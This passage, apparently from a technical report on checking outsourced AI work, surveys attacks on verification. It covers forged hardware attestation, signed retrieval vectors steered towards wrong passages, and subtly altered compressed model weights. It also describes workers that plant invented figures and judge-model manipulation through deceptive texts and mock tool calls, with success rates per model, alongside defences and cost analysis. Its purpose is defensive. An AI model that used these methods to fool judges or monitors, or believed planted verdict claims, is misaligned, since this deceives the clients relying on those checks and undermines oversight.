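- De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a small board that makes the memory silently discard new data, so the processor reads old data instead. The board takes minutes to install, runs at full memory speed, and let them forge reports on Intel machines.
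- XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD servers that needs only software. Whoever controls the host system can forge valid reports without touching the hardware.
- Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar tested seven ways of tying a report to an encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that none stopped an attacker from showing the client a genuine server's report while diverting its data to another machine.

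Physical attacks are the most serious for a client that hires a stranger, because the stranger may own the machine. In the $10 example, a worker that saves $7 on each fake recovers the cost of $1,000 of attack equipment after 143 jobs. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that attestation is stronger evidence when the machine is in a guarded data centre. The client then also needs the data centre's operator to sign a statement that it holds that particular machine, so the client is trusting the operator instead of the worker. Running the same job with several independent operators, as in refereed delegation, reduces how much the client has to trust each one, but every additional operator could also leak the client's secrets.

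### When the signature covers the wrong thing

A valid signature from an honest-looking publisher may not cover what the verifier uses. Two 2026 studies measured this problem, one for documents and one for models.

An AI system that looks things up in a document collection usually turns each passage into a *vector*, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning as a direction. It also turns the question into a vector, then retrieves the passages whose vectors make the smallest angles with it. Because computing vectors is slow on small devices, publishers often ship them with the text and sign the whole package. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) points out that this signature doesn't show that the vectors were computed from the text. A dishonest publisher can ship harmless passages with vectors that make the system retrieve the wrong ones.

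A verifier can recompute the vectors, but honest results differ slightly between machines, so it has to allow some deviation. Suppose the right passage is 40° from the question and the next one is 45° away. If the verifier allows 8° of deviation, the attacker can turn the second passage's vector to 37° from the question so that it ranks first. In general, the attack succeeds whenever the gap between the two angles is smaller than the allowed deviation. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured these gaps for thousands of questions with two models that compute vectors.

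| Deviation allowed | What it allows for | Questions exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04° | Rounding on different processors | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| 2.6° | A seemingly strict similarity of 0.999 | 17% to 25% |
| 25.3° | An 8-bit version of one of the models | 98% to 100% |

They also attacked a compressed index of 57,638 documents. All 60 altered vectors passed the check, and the attacker's document came first for a quarter of the targeted questions. In another test, run on a Raspberry Pi (a small computer), they used altered vectors to retrieve a note saying that the collection didn't contain the requested information. The share of correct answers fell from 75% to 39% with the widest tolerance. It barely changed with the 2.6° tolerance, because turning an unrelated note's vector towards the question takes a much larger deviation.

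The safest remedy is to ignore the publisher's vectors and compute new ones, which took the Raspberry Pi 42 to 73 seconds for 1,745 pieces of text. If the index is compressed, the verifier can instead compare the publisher's codes with its own. It accepts a mismatch only where its own calculation falls so close to a boundary that rounding could explain it, and then substitutes its own code. In the tests, this check accepted every honestly computed vector and caught all 60 altered ones. It takes as much computing as replacing every vector, but it also reveals tampering with the index.

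Models have a similar problem. Developers sign the original weights, but people often run a compressed version that someone else made. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. None included enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression and be sure of getting the same file.

The files were often reproducible. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four collections by one publisher. Using only the information on the collections' pages, they could rebuild one exactly. They could rebuild seven after adding two missing details: how strongly to compress each part of the model, and whether the processor rounds between a multiplication and the addition that follows it. Requiring everyone to use the same rounding would make little difference to quality. In their test, the choice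 of rounding changed the model's prediction error by 0.06%, which could be chance.

If a verifier accepted files that were merely close to the expected one, an attacker could again tamper with them undetected. Liu and Tsai changed the weights for a single word by amounts too small for their statistical tests to detect, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". They therefore recommend that whoever compresses a model sign a list of everything used to produce the compressed file, including the settings and the data used to tune the compression. Independent parties would rebuild the file and publish their results in a public log, so an ordinary client would only have to look up the result and compare one hash. This can't help if the original model is malicious, because a faithful compression of it will pass.

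### Making the worker move first

Some protections depend on the worker committing to its work before the client draws its random sample, as in Freivalds' check and the sampled proofs of inference.

Suppose a market report contains 40 figures with sources, and the worker has invented four of them. A client that checks ten figures at random finds at least one invention with probability

1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.70.

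If the worker can predict which ten items the client will check, it puts its fabricated items among the other 30, and the probability of catching one falls to zero. The client does the same amount of checking whether or not the worker can predict the sample, and the commitment adds only one hash and perhaps one message.

The worker has to commit to the evidence as well as the report. Otherwise, a worker that learns which figures the client has drawn to check can publish pages that support only those. To prevent this, the worker can include a hash of each cited page in its commitment, or the client can keep its draw secret until it has downloaded the pages. As with sampled proofs, the worker may commit only once per job.

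If the client draws the sample alone, the worker has to trust that the draw is fair. Instead, each can commit to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and use the sum to determine the sample. Whoever reveals last can work out the sum first and could refuse to reveal if the sample is unfavourable, so the contract has to count a refusal as a loss.

For compressed models, Liu and Tsai prefer rebuilding the whole file, because spot checks rarely find a single altered block.

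### Separating the work from the judge's instructions

A judge model receives the client's instructions and the worker's output as text, and may confuse the two. Most model services let clients label each message with a role. Instructions from the *system* role have the most authority, followed by those from the *user* and then the results of tools. OpenAI's published rules for its models give tool results no authority. A client might therefore present the worker's output as the result of an invented tool, hoping the judge will ignore any instructions in it.

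*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, May 2026) tested this on seven judge models and three tasks: grading school maths answers, scoring replies from 1 to 10, and choosing the better of two replies. For each combination of judge and task, three other models wrote deceptive texts, saw how the judge responded, and improved the texts over seven rounds. The researchers then tried the best texts on new questions.

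Attacks clearly succeeded more often with the invented tool in 29 of 60 comparisons and less often in one. The other 30 were inconclusive. In maths grading, attacks succeeded more often with the tool in 17 of 21 comparisons. The table shows how often judges accepted text that contained no solution.

| Judge | Everything in one user message | Invented tool | Warning, no tool | Warning and invented tool |
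|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48% | 53% | 34% | 15% |

The deceptive texts typically repeated the desired verdict and claimed that some system had already confirmed the answer. Gros and Gleave suggest that models believe such claims more readily when they come from a tool because search engines and calculators are usually right during training. Models can still believe a tool result even though its low authority is supposed to stop them from obeying it.

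Warning the judge that an answer may try to manipulate its verdict adds almost nothing to the cost of a check. With GPT-5.4 and no stake, the warning would make a large difference in the $10 example. An audit rate of 0.71 deters faking if manipulation works 2% of the time, but no audit rate is enough if it works 63% of the time. Across all models and tasks, however, warnings clearly helped in only seven of 42 comparisons and hurt in three, so a client has to test them on its own judge. Letting the judge reason before it answers may help more. For GPT-5.4-mini with the invented tool, moderate reasoning cut manipulation's success rate from 97% to 27%. Judges were also much harder to manipulate when choosing between two replies than when grading, with success rates mostly below 10% without the tool.

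Other methods separate data from instructions more strictly. StruQ and SecAlign train the model to do this, and CaMeL fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. These methods target planted instructions, so an invented sales figure can still mislead the judge.

### Fetching the evidence independently

To catch an invented sales figure, the client can ignore the worker's copies of its sources and look for the evidence itself. This protects against altered copies and pages the worker published, as long as the client doesn't simply follow the worker's links or trust the first search results.

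Several sources are better than one only if they are independent, meaning that no single mistake or attacker could change them all. Suppose three news sites report that a van maker sold 4,200 vans last month. If all three took the number from the maker's press release, the client has only one source, and a false press release makes all three wrong. Identical wording, the same typing error or a shared owner can reveal a common origin. Perfect agreement can also reveal one when the figures should differ slightly. For example, a vehicle registration office counts new number plates, so its total should be close to the maker's sales figure but rarely identical.

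The client can make an attack harder by choosing its sources before it reads the report, and by preferring sources that get the fact in different ways. If it uses the median of five independent figures, an attacker has to alter at least three of them to push the result outside the range of the honest figures. If all five are copied from one press release, the attacker only has to alter that release.

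*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that each page carry a signed certificate listing the pages it draws on, so that an agent could trace a claim back to its first source. The agent could then give less weight to a chain of AI-written pages that never reaches a human-written one. A dishonest publisher could still leave out a source or falsely claim human authorship, and the proposal relies on legal and reputational penalties to discourage this.

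### How much of the advantage remains?

Suppose a cited report costs $8 to produce, as in the $10 example. Checking it against the worker's own copies of the sources costs $1, which saves $7 compared with producing it. If the verifier retrieves the sources itself and compares them with others, the check costs $6 and saves $2. The ratio G/V falls from 8 to 1.33, and protecting the inputs uses up about 71% of the original saving.

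Without a stake, the client needs a ratio of at least 2.8 to hire anyone, so it can afford only the quick check. With a $60 stake, the client can afford either check because it has to check only one report in ten.

| Check | G/V | Client's gain per job, no stake | Client's gain per job, $60 stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the worker's copies | 8 | $1.30 | $1.90 |
| Retrieve and cross-check | 1.33 | −$2.20 | $1.40 |

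The first row assumes that the worker's copies are genuine. If the worker can deceive the quick check 90% of the time, the client has to check every report even with the stake, and its gain falls to $1.00, less than with the careful check. If deception works only 60% of the time, quick checks on a quarter of the reports are enough, and the client keeps $1.75. With this stake, the careful check is the cheaper deterrent only when deception works more than five times in six. A client may still prefer the careful check at lower rates, because it rarely knows how often deception works, and a single false report may cost far more than the fee.

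The client can recover much of the advantage by reusing evidence. If ten reports rely on the same sources, the client needs to retrieve and compare those sources only once. The extra $5 then comes to $0.50 per report, so each check costs $1.50 and G/V rises to 5.3. Even without a stake, the client gains $0.95 per job.
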